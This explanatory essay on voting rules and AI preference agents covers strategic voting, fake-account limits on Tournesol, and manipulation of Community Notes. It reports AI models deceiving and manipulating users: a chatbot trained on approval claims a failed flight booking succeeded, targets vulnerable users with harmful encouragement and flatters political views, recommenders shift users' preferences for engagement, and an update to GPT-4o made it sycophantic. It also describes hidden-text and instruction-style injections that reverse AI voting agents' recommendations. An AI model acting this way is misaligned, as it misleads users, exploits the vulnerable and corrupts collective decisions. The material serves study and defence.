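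Workers who studied the explanations that won the open voting said they learned more than workers who studied the winners of the hidden voting. Their test scores were also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and outside professors rated the two sets of explanations about equally good. Nobody in the experiment was trying to rig the result. A council could reasonably show running totals while residents sift through 500 suggestions, when a good idea might otherwise go unnoticed, and hide the totals during the vote on the final few.

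### Why honest voting is not always the best strategy

People may also misreport their preferences to get a better result, as in the Borda count example earlier. This can also happen when only first choices count. Suppose 40 residents want to close a street to cars and 35 want to leave it open. Another 25 want to close it only at weekends, but would rather leave it open than close it completely. If everyone votes for their favourite, full closure wins with 40 votes. If the 25 vote to leave the street open instead, that option wins by 60 to 40, and they get a result they prefer to full closure.

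Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the rule cannot completely remove this problem. Gibbard published first, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, then either one person always decides the result, or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false ranking.

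The theorem has some useful exceptions. In a majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. Another is a choice along a scale, such as the size of a parking charge, if everybody prefers amounts closer to their favourite. Suppose five residents want charges of £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5, and the council adopts the median, £3. The resident who wants £5 gains nothing by demanding £50, because the median stays at £3.

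Voting rules that use chance can also reward false rankings. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) considers rules that never choose an option if everyone prefers another. It shows that when three or more options can win, the only such rules that never reward a false ranking pick a voter at random and adopt that voter's favourite. The maximal lotteries described earlier work differently, so they can reward false rankings.

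The theorem doesn't show how often lying benefits the voter. In a large secret ballot, few voters know enough about everyone else's votes to work out which false vote would help them. An app with live totals would give them that information, and a preference agent could do the calculation for its owner.

### What people do when they know their likes count

If the council trained a political model on everyday likes, people would also have a reason to change what they liked. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues studied the same kind of behaviour with music in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the software would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song, and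 gave a third group no such information.

The group that thought likes mattered pressed like or dislike on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that thought listening time mattered. The player chose songs at random for everybody, so the difference came from what the researchers had told each group. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also pressed the buttons on about 3.6 more songs than people who thought the study was about the public's taste.

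In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they tried to steer their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too much of the same. Existing records of likes therefore already reflect a good deal of strategic behavior, even though nobody has yet used them to make laws.

A person who knows how the system works could think of a like as having three effects:

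value of a like = enjoyment now + effect on future recommendations + effect on public decisions

The model used by Cen and colleagues covers roughly the first two. Participants in their experiment were mostly trying to help the software learn what they wanted, and people training a personal agent would often do the same. But if likes fed one shared model of public opinion, a supporter of the rent cap would have a reason to like every video in favour of it, even the dull ones, and to avoid a landlord's videos even if she enjoys them. One person's likes would make little difference in a large town, so most people might not bother, but a campaign could ask thousands of supporters to do this.

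People who did not know about the system would carry on as before and have less influence. Giving each person the same total weight would stop the campaigners from gaining by pressing the like button more often, but their likes would still be misleading. The civic button described earlier would avoid most of this because it asks a yes-or-no question, and if the majority decides, nobody can gain by answering dishonestly.

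### Limiting what one account can do

Fake accounts let one person cast many votes. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 report that Facebook had removed 15 billion of them in two years. Identity checks like those in the Cypriot app would keep most fake accounts out of a public vote. Tournesol, the video-rating project, is open to strangers, so it instead limits how much each account can change a score.

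An ordinary median can't do this when an item has few ratings. If only one account has rated a video, the median is whatever that account chose. The method that Allouah and colleagues propose picks the score z that makes this total as small as possible:

z² / (2L) + sum over raters of |z − rating|

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards zero, the score of a video that nobody has rated, and a smaller L makes the pull stronger. Each account can then move the result by at most L, however extreme its rating. Tournesol sets L at 0.1. The table shows the effect on some invented ratings:

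| Ratings | Mean | Ordinary median | Robust median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fake account gives −100 | −100 | −100 | −0.1 |
| 20 honest people give 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 honest people give 2, 5 fake accounts give −100 | −18.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 honest people give 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The five fake accounts move the result from 2 to 1.5, a change of exactly five times L. But a thousand fake accounts could still move it by up to 100, so Tournesol also needs to limit the influence of large groups of them.

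*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, since revised) describes the version that Tournesol has run since September 2023. It first trusts people whose email addresses come from organisations that don't give addresses to everyone who asks. Trusted users can vouch for others, who gain part of a vote. One user's vouching can add at most four votes' worth of trust in total, no matter how many accounts the user vouches for or how many those accounts vouch for in turn.

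Tournesol counts ratings from accounts that nobody has vouched for, but limits their influence. On each video, accounts with little or no trust together get two extra votes plus 10 per cent of the number of trusted votes. If 30 fully trusted people rate a video, a thousand unknown accounts share five votes and can move its score by at most 0.5.

Tournesol also now uses a score near the 20th percentile instead of the median, so a video that 60 per cent of volunteers love and 40 per cent hate gets a low score. This favours videos that nearly everyone approves of, but it also lets a hostile group lower a video's score with fewer accounts than a friendly group would need to raise it.

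### What honest users lose

The last row of the table shows a drawback of this protection. Ten honest people all give the video a 2, but it scores only 1, and it would take 20 of them for it to score 2. This matters on Tournesol because the average video appears in only about 11 comparisons. Tournesol has about 190,000 comparisons, each between two videos, spread over 35,000 videos.

Honest newcomers also lose influence. If 100 of them rated the video with 30 trusted raters, they would share the same five votes, so each would have a twentieth of a vote. If a thousand fake accounts then rated it too, each newcomer's share would fall to less than a two-hundredth. Private ratings get half the usual weight, because outsiders can't check them for signs of an attack. That is a serious drawback for somebody who wants to recommend a video criticising their employer, and a public vote could hardly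 give secret ballots less weight.

Allouah and colleagues also calculated how many honest ratings would guarantee that their full method recovers scores on which everyone agrees, even if each person rates only some items and uses the scale differently:

ratings needed per item = (8 / L) × (largest gap between scores / smallest gap)²

If L is 0.1 and the largest gap is four times the smallest, the worst-case guarantee requires more than 1,280 ratings for every item, though the method usually needs far fewer. In a simulation with 150 voters and no attackers, setting L at 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly. Hoang and colleagues also found in simulations that a larger L gave more accurate results when most users were honest. Whoever sets L therefore has to guess how many users are attackers.

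### Pretending to belong to the other side

Bridging has a different weakness, because its results depend on which side the software assigns each rater to. In the earlier Community Notes example, all 80 left-leaning raters found Note P helpful, none of the 20 right-leaning raters did, and X would not publish it. Suppose five left-wing activists spent months rating notes as right-leaning users do, then marked Note P as helpful. Approval among raters classed as right-leaning would rise to five out of 25, or 20 per cent. The note's intercept would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, enough for X to publish it.

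Only five of the 105 accounts are dishonest, but they matter because the small camp has as much influence as the large one. X's penalties and extra checks would make this manipulation harder in practice, and the activists would have to spend months helping to publish notes they disagree with. Even so, Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that disinformation groups had infiltrated Community Notes and were coordinating their ratings.

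### Hall's two agents

An outsider may be able to change what an agent reads, even if they can't change the count. Andrew Hall tried this on the two agents he built for Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He built a personal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it an overview of his views on how companies should be run. He then tested it on a deliberately difficult case, a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report how its AI might endanger human rights. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given.

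Hall then added text to the proposal that the model could read but humans could not see. The text made false claims about who supported the proposal, and the agent now recommended voting yes. Hall says that current models often detect such text and object to it, but that it sometimes works. He needed about ten minutes to find a way to reverse the vote.

His second agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, followed the principles of the proxy adviser ISS and agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals. Changes of wording that swayed the model without those principles had much less effect on this agent. But Hall reversed its position on a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity programmes by adding a visible section that presented the subject as a priority for investors. He admits that the section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

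These tests show that such reversals can happen, but not how often, because Hall searched for cases that worked. Newer models may be harder to fool. The agents probably differed because a detailed policy gives a model firmer grounds for rejecting an irrelevant claim than a general description of someone's outlook. The agreement rate also changed with Hall's wording of the agent's instructions, so whoever writes them can influence the vote too.

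### Attacks on AI-written consensus statements

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues measured how often attacks work on a related task, in which a model reads several people's opinions and writes a statement for the group. The opinions came from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. For 62 of these questions, the researchers replaced one person's opinion with a text designed to manipulate the model. They tested seven fairly small language models and checked whether the final statement kept its original position, which could be agreement, disagreement or no clear side.

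Attacks worked best when opinion was evenly balanced, and attackers also have the most to gain when a vote is close. Texts pushing for agreement shifted the position to agreement on 79 per cent of the statements where it had been unclear and 58 per cent of those where it had been disagreement. Texts pushing for disagreement were less effective, shifting the position to disagreement on 49 per cent of the unclear statements and 35 per cent of those where it had been agreement.

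Texts that gave the model orders worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. Checking facts, a good response to human propaganda, would therefore miss some of the most effective attacks. With nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. If that pattern held elsewhere, some parties would gain more than others from the same weakness.

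The researchers then added three defences, one after another, to the model LLaMA 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and removes attacks | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a position and short reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the model to work out the majority before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the attacks and removed no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements were still wrong, probably because small models are bad at counting. Even with the attack gone, the model could misjudge what most of the remaining people thought. Training it to list each person's position and count them before writing the statement brought by far the largest improvement. A model given a calculator for the count still got 29.6 per cent of the statements wrong, so arithmetic was not the only problem.

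One statement in five was still wrong with all three defences in place. The defences also changed the position of about 15 per cent of statements when there was no attack. The 99.3 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for real use, because the attacks came from a fixed list and nobody rewrote them to get past the detector. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector until they find a way round it. Larger models might do better, but the study did not test any.

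### One text, many votes

Agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same text in the same way, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. Human voters vary more, and a leaflet that wins over one person may annoy the next. A proposal's author can also test hundreds of versions on the model in private and submit the one that works best, whereas a campaign aimed at people can test its slogans on a focus group but not on the actual voters.

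The effect on the result depends on how widely people use the model:

rise in support = m × n × f

Here m is the share of all votes cast by agents using the model, n is the share of those agents that would have voted no, and f is the share of these no votes that the text switches to yes. If agents using the model cast 40 per cent of the votes, 55 per cent of them would have voted no, and the text switches a fifth of those no votes, support rises by 4.4 percentage points. That would take a proposal from 47 per cent to just over 51. Hall's tests are too small to estimate f, which would probably vary with how much each agent knows about its owner.

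Hall makes the plausible forecast that people who draft ballot measures will start writing them for the major models, much as web publishers write for search engines. If three systems came to cast most shareholder votes, a company or an activist could study those three instead of lobbying millions of investors.

Influence over shareholder votes is already concentrated, however. Free Systems reports that ISS and Glass Lewis have more than 90 per cent of the market for proxy advice, and that a recommendation from ISS may move the vote by 20 percentage points. Anyone who wants to win a shareholder vote already has good reason to write with those two firms in mind.

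Agents also have two advantages over human voters. They all read the same public document, which opponents can examine, whereas a campaign can send different messages to different voters. Once somebody finds a weakness in a model, its supplier may also be able to correct it for every agent at once.

### Checking the text and the result

A council could start by converting every proposal to plain, visible text in a fixed format. This would remove hidden additions like the one in Hall's first test and make an out-of-place section easier to notice. It would not stop an author from choosing ordinary words that make a model more likely to favor the proposal.

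Hall recommends building agents that look at what a proposal would require and give little weight to claims about who supports it. He also wants software to warn users when a small change of wording reverses the recommendation. An agent could, for example, read several neutral rewrites of each proposal and ask its owner whenever the rewrites led to different votes. But these questions use up the attention that agents are supposed to save. Attackers could also word a proposal to confuse the agents of likely opponents, whose votes would go uncast if the owners didn't answer. Hall would use AI as one adviser among several and would not let his agent vote unsupervised.

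The council could also check the result without knowing how an attack might work. Before counting the agents' votes, it could ask a random sample of 400 owners to vote for themselves, then compare their votes with their agents' votes. If the agents favoured the proposal much more than their owners did, the council should not count the agents' votes, whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary error. With agents that are right three times out of four, the measured gap would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the check would probably catch a shift of ten points but could easily miss the 4.4-point shift in the example above.

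## How a system trained on approval can change what people want

Unlike an attack on ratings or agents, a recommender system can distort the result without anyone trying to cheat, because it influences the same people whose reactions train it. It chooses what Ines sees, she likes some of it, and her likes adjust the model that chooses what she sees next. After a few months, her likes reflect what the system has shown her as well as the tastes she started with.

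A system trained to earn future likes can do so in two ways. It can learn what Ines wants and show it to her, or it can make her want something that is easier to supply. The second can happen without any engineer intending it, because training strengthens whatever brings in more likes, and a like counts the same whether or not the system changed what the person wants.

### A two-week example

Suppose an app shows Ines ten posts a week, either planning news or angry posts about drivers. At first she would like six of the ten if they were planning news and four if they were angry posts. A week of angry posts changes her tastes, so that she would then like nine of ten angry posts but only two of ten planning posts.

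| Week 1 | Week 2 | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning news | Planning news | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Planning news | Angry posts | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Angry posts | Planning news | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Angry posts | Angry posts | 4 + 9 = 13 |

A system that looks only one week ahead shows planning news both times and gets 12 likes. A system that maximises the two-week total shows angry posts and gets 13. It loses two likes in the first week and gains three in the second. In general, changing a taste pays when:

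likes gained per later week × number of later weeks > likes lost at the start

Over a year, the angry posts would gain 153 likes for the two lost.

It is harder to say which plan is better for Ines. By her original tastes, two weeks of angry posts are worth 8 likes and two weeks of planning news are worth 12. By her new tastes, the angry posts are worth 18 and the planning news 4. Most people would call the change education if the angry posts were instead guides to the council's budget, which she found dull until she understood them, but the numbers could be identical.

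Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example about a man called Bob in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them, but seeing them converts him, and the system gains 100 points for each later showing. Its total is positive from the third showing onwards. They point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so we can't judge whether it is from the numbers alone.

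### The next response or a long series

Many recommender systems predict only a user's next reaction. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a series of choices. Only these systems can learn to give up some reward now to change a person's tastes and collect more later.

Banning long-term optimisation would not solve the problem. If Ines had liked seven of ten angry posts at the start, a system that looked one week ahead would have shown them to her and changed her tastes anyway. Looking only a short way ahead also causes some harm. Clickbait gets the next click but gradually makes people distrust the recommendations, and only a system that counts later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice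 of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Early simulations

Researchers first studied these incentives with simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users started with similar tastes. Users chose more predictably when their tastes lay in either of two other parts of the circle, so a system could please them more reliably by shifting their tastes there.

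The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the users' preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a recommender on all three scores, which penalised it for moving people away from the last two sets of preferences.

| What the recommender maximised | Score by preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
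|---|---|---|---|
| Next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long series, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards one point on the circle. Judged by their starting preferences, what it showed them had slightly negative value. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the long-term recommender. A company funded by advertising might not accept that loss, but a council could.

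A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score, putting it at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated political news recommendation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. "User tampering" is their term for a recommender manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement later. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users prefer their own side's articles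 more strongly, an effect that some research on real social media has also found.

With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the series to infer their views. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to shift centrists, because nothing it showed them made them more likely to click later. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in the training data.

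Both simulations had the possibility of manipulation built in. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, and Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into their simulated users. The results therefore show that a system trained in the ordinary way finds such opportunities where they exist, but not how common they are. In the news simulation, manipulation gained very few clicks. A crude rule that recommended articles at random ten times and then stuck with the most-clicked source got about as many, so a platform could probably forbid manipulation without losing many clicks.

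### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can influence people in more ways than a ranked list can, because they can write a different argument for each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to users and the researchers trained it on their reactions. The new version then talked to more users.

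The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing. It learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, since users couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree strongly with whatever political views the user seemed to hold, including extreme ones.

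In the experiment most relevant to voting, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. The chatbot scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before its training.

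The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them.

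No real person took part, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable users to reward bad behaviour. But the finding about the 2 per cent does not depend on most people being vulnerable. In a town of 50,000 adults, 2 per cent is 1,000 people. If a chatbot persuaded all of them to switch from no to yes, support for a proposal would rise from 49 to 51 per cent, yet a random sample of 400 residents would include only about eight of those 1,000 people.

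Meta has tested training of this kind on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would get a Love reaction (a heart), which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained versions of the chatbot that put moderate or heavy weight on predicted hearts, alongside helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to an ordinary version.

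| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye to users who had just arrived. The trial shows that training on approval raises approval, but can also make answers less useful. It did not measure whether the users' own views or wishes changed.

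### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

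The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so it was a poor check on the results of that training.

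More recent research suggests that removing the thumbs data would not produce a neutral chatbot. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study examined preference training in general, not reactions from a live product, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account.

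One of the three tests measured how often a model agreed with opinions the user had just stated, including political ones. Models that had only learned to predict text agreed about 72 per cent of the time, while the finished models agreed 92 to 94 per cent of the time. Earlier findings about the role of human raters are mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's training data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

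There is also direct evidence that agreeable chatbots affect people. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. These findings concern personal conflicts rather than elections, but Yang and colleagues cite other research in which such chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

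These experiments cover separate parts of the loop. Training on approval changes a chatbot, and an agreeable chatbot can change what people intend to do while earning more approval. The experiments do not show that a system in public use has steered people's politics to collect more likes.

### When the vote counter also persuades

A streaming service that gives its customers a taste for low-quality reality shows may lead them to watch worse television. The problem is more serious when a council counts the same kind of feedback as votes, because the system that influences people's views also supplies the evidence of what they want. Election officials don't write campaign leaflets, partly because people wouldn't trust their count if they did.

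A well-meaning council could create the wrong incentive by rewarding the software for the share of decisions that residents approve. The software could raise that share by finding better plans, or by showing residents posts that make them content with poor ones. In the second case, the council could point to a genuine majority for a plan that residents would have rejected a year earlier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a system that passes its own objectives into users' preferences while appearing to serve their wishes.

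A preference agent can have the same problem with one person. Suppose Ines's agent explains each of its votes and learns from her thumbs-up. It may learn to vote as she would, or to write explanations she finds convincing whatever the vote was. She would make few corrections in either case. Comparing the agent's votes with her own can expose an outside attack, but it would not help here, because once the agent has persuaded Ines, she agrees with it. At a minimum, the council should give her the record of the agent's votes, because the agent could misreport one, as Williams's chatbot misreported a booking.

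### Parties and newspapers change minds too

Defenders of these systems can reply that there are no uninfluenced preferences to protect. Parties try to change people's minds, newspapers choose what to put on the front page, and deliberation is meant to let people change their opinions. People also often need experience to find out what they value, as *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues about consumers, so a system that never affected anyone's views would have to keep them from learning anything. For example, someone who has never lived near a car-free street may be wrong about whether they would like one.

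This is a good reply to anyone who wants a system with no influence at all, but it does not show that every kind of influence is acceptable. Parties' leaflets are public, and their rivals answer them. A personal feed lacks both safeguards because nobody else sees what it showed Ines.

People can stop using a feed they dislike. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who do something similar, and in one version they stop consuming the content once their opinions have drifted far enough from where they began. But leaving protects only people who notice the drift, and anyone who leaves a voting app also gives up a vote.

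### Telling influence from manipulation

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with their new views is not enough, because Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, would say yes. Relying on their earlier views is no better, because it would lock them into opinions they formed before they knew much. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

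Under their most cautious proposal, influence is acceptable only if the person would prefer it to having no system under every set of preferences they might come to hold. If Ines would read planning news without the system, the angry posts fail this test because her original tastes rate them lower. The budget guides have the same ratings and also fail, so the test rules out a good deal of education along with manipulation.

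A workable standard therefore also has to cover how the change came about. The first condition is that people know somebody is trying to influence them and can find out how. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports the argument that unconscious methods violate autonomy because people cannot then understand why they have a preference. It also suggests asking people which ways of changing their preferences they accept. A council could do this before switching on a feed.

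The influence should also work by giving people accurate information or reasons they can assess. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between changes that come from learning and changes in basic values, which leave a person no better informed. If Ines opposes a bridge repair until she reads that the bridge is unsafe, her new view has a better basis than her old one. Her view gains no better basis if she comes to care less about safety because she is bored of seeing it in her feed.

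In politics, opponents should also be able to see the message and answer it. Nobody should single people out for their weaknesses, as Williams's chatbot did, and whoever counts the votes should gain nothing from the change. An accurate budget guide that every resident receives can meet all these conditions. A feed that shows Ines angry posts because they raise her total of likes fails most of them. Some human campaigning would also fail, such as adverts that play on one person's fears where no rival can see them, and that seems right.

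Such standards are difficult to apply to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for identifying when a chatbot has distorted a user's values. One sign is that the user later says they felt "talked into" a moral position, and there must be explicit evidence that the chatbot was the cause. This avoids mistaking ordinary changes of mind for manipulation, but it misses users who never noticed the chatbot's influence.

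### Which remedies would help

The simplest remedy is to separate the feed from the voting tool. Different organisations would run them, likes in the feed would not count as votes, and votes would not train the feed. The voting tool would show everyone each question in the same neutral form. Training would then no longer reward the feed for changing votes, and the council would no longer have a conflict of interest. A commercial feed optimised for clicks could still change people's politics as a side effect, but that problem exists under ordinary elections too.

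If a council runs a feed, it should keep a comparison group. It could randomly assign 1,000 residents to see posts in random order and another 1,000 to see the ranked feed, then ask both groups the same questions. A difference in support of more than about 4.4 percentage points would probably be due to the ranking. With 5,000 in each group, the council could detect a difference of about two points.

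However, average support can stay at 50 per cent while the feed moves one half of the town from 60 to 70 per cent and the other half from 40 to 30. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised its users in much this way, so the council should compare people who held similar views at the start. Even then, it could easily miss a system that targeted 2 per cent of residents. The comparison group is somewhat affected too, because its members talk to neighbours who see the ranked feed, and if most posts on the website are angry, most of the random posts they see will be as well.

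*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes turning such a comparison into a limit on how far a system may move people from a baseline, in any one step and in total. This would catch large, rapid shifts. But somebody has to choose the limit. A truthful warning about an unsafe bridge ought to change many minds quickly, so the council would do better to treat a breach as a reason to investigate than as proof of manipulation.

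People could also check what the system has inferred about them. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that lists a person's inferred interests in plain words and gives the person's corrections priority over later inferences. Ines might notice that her list now included "anger at drivers" and remove it. But few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written, so this check is probably most useful to people who are already suspicious.

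Finally, the council could ask for considered judgements instead of quick reactions, for example by putting the question to people a week after they last saw the feed, with the best arguments from each side. This should reduce the effect of a passing mood, but if Bob's taste had changed lastingly, he would still sincerely give his new opinion.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery that people soon tire of, but it also gives the system a longer period in which it can increase its reward by changing people. The council should therefore keep some of the considered answers out of training and use them only to check the system.

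## Whether a citizen can hand a vote to a model

Even if an agent predicted Ines's votes accurately, resisted outside attacks and never influenced her tastes, the council would still have to decide whether to count its vote as hers. Some philosophers are sceptical, including Johannes Himmelreich, who took up the question in *Should We Automate Democracy?* (2022), but the case in favour is better than it first sounds.

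### The case for delegation

Citizens already leave most political decisions to others. In many European elections they vote for a party that has already ranked its candidates. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) treats such arrangements as precedents for delegating votes, and lists algorithms among the possible delegates. One of its examples is Texas, where voters could then back all of a party's candidates with a single mark and still choose somebody else in a particular race. Gudiño-Rosero adds that new communication technologies have repeatedly changed the role of parties and other intermediaries since the printing press, and on this view software agents would be one more intermediary.

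Besides representing a mix of views that no party offers, an agent might do the job better in other ways. A voter who regrets her choice of MP may have to wait years for the next election, but she could dismiss an agent at any time. An MP follows a few subjects closely and usually votes with the party on the rest, whereas an agent could read every clause of every bill. Tantum Collins, in *Democracy on Mars 3*, imagines AI representatives with more expertise in each area of policy than any human, operating around the clock. Human legislators differ in influence, so some constituents' votes carry more weight than others. Collins thinks software could give every voter equal bargaining power and explain why each decision went as it did.

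Defenders can also argue that agents can vote on questions citizens have no time to judge. Grandi (2018) starts from the same shortage of attention as Hidalgo and argues for "voting avatars" in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*. If Ines has no time to read a fisheries bill, then without an agent she would have no say on it, or only whatever say her party's MPs gave her, so the agent's vote doesn't displace her careful judgement. This is the best argument for delegation, but it is much weaker for a question she has thought about for years.

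The precedents only cover letting someone else make laws, though. A voter who picks a party list or an MP still marks the ballot herself and so chooses who will make them.

### What electoral law lets a voter hand over

Democracies disagree about whether another person may cast someone's ballot in a public election:

| Country | Can somebody else cast the vote? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | A helper may only carry out a choice the voter has made |
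| United States | Generally no | Voters who cannot see, read or mark the ballot may choose a helper, but not their employer or union |
| France | Yes, without giving a reason | The proxy must be a voter and may hold only one proxy issued in France |
| United Kingdom | Yes, on application | A proxy may act for at most two voters living in the country |
| Netherlands | Yes | A voter may cast at most two proxy votes, together with their own |

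Germany's federal electoral law comes closest to addressing preference agents, although it was written with human helpers in mind. It allows citizens to vote only once and only personally, which includes voting by post, and forbids voting through a representative. It also bans help that replaces or changes the voter's own decision, as an agent would if it worked out Ines's vote from her likes.

France is much more permissive. A French voter can cancel a proxy at any time, or vote in person if she reaches the polling station before the proxy holder does. These rules are a good model for any system in which agents vote unless their owners stop them.

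Even the permissive countries assume that the proxy is a human, usually a friend or relative, and they limit how many votes one person can collect. A company whose model voted for a million customers would defeat the purpose of those limits, even if each customer had a separate agent. These rules cover public elections. Companies, parties and DAOs set their own, so agents are likely to vote there first. Parliaments can change electoral law, so the present rules don't show what the law ought to be.

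### Why a correct prediction is not consent

An estate agent may know that a couple would accept £300,000 for their house, but can't sell it until they agree. Until then, the couple can refuse, wait or change their minds for no good reason. Acting on a prediction of their answer takes that freedom away even when the prediction is right, because nobody finds out what they would have done if asked.

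Defenders of preference agents can reasonably reply that Ines could appoint an agent to vote for her, just as the couple could sign a document that lets somebody sell the house for them. Her consent would then come from the appointment, and the agent's predictions would only guide how it used the authority she had given it.

A citizen can hand her vote to an AI agent if she really appoints it, which means she has to know that it will vote, know which decisions it covers and be able to end the arrangement. A council that built an agent for every resident from old likes would not have their consent, however accurate the agents were. Appointments can also become outdated. Hidalgo asks whether the preferences people give their agents should expire, and yearly renewal seems sensible, since few people would think to cancel an agent they had forgotten about.

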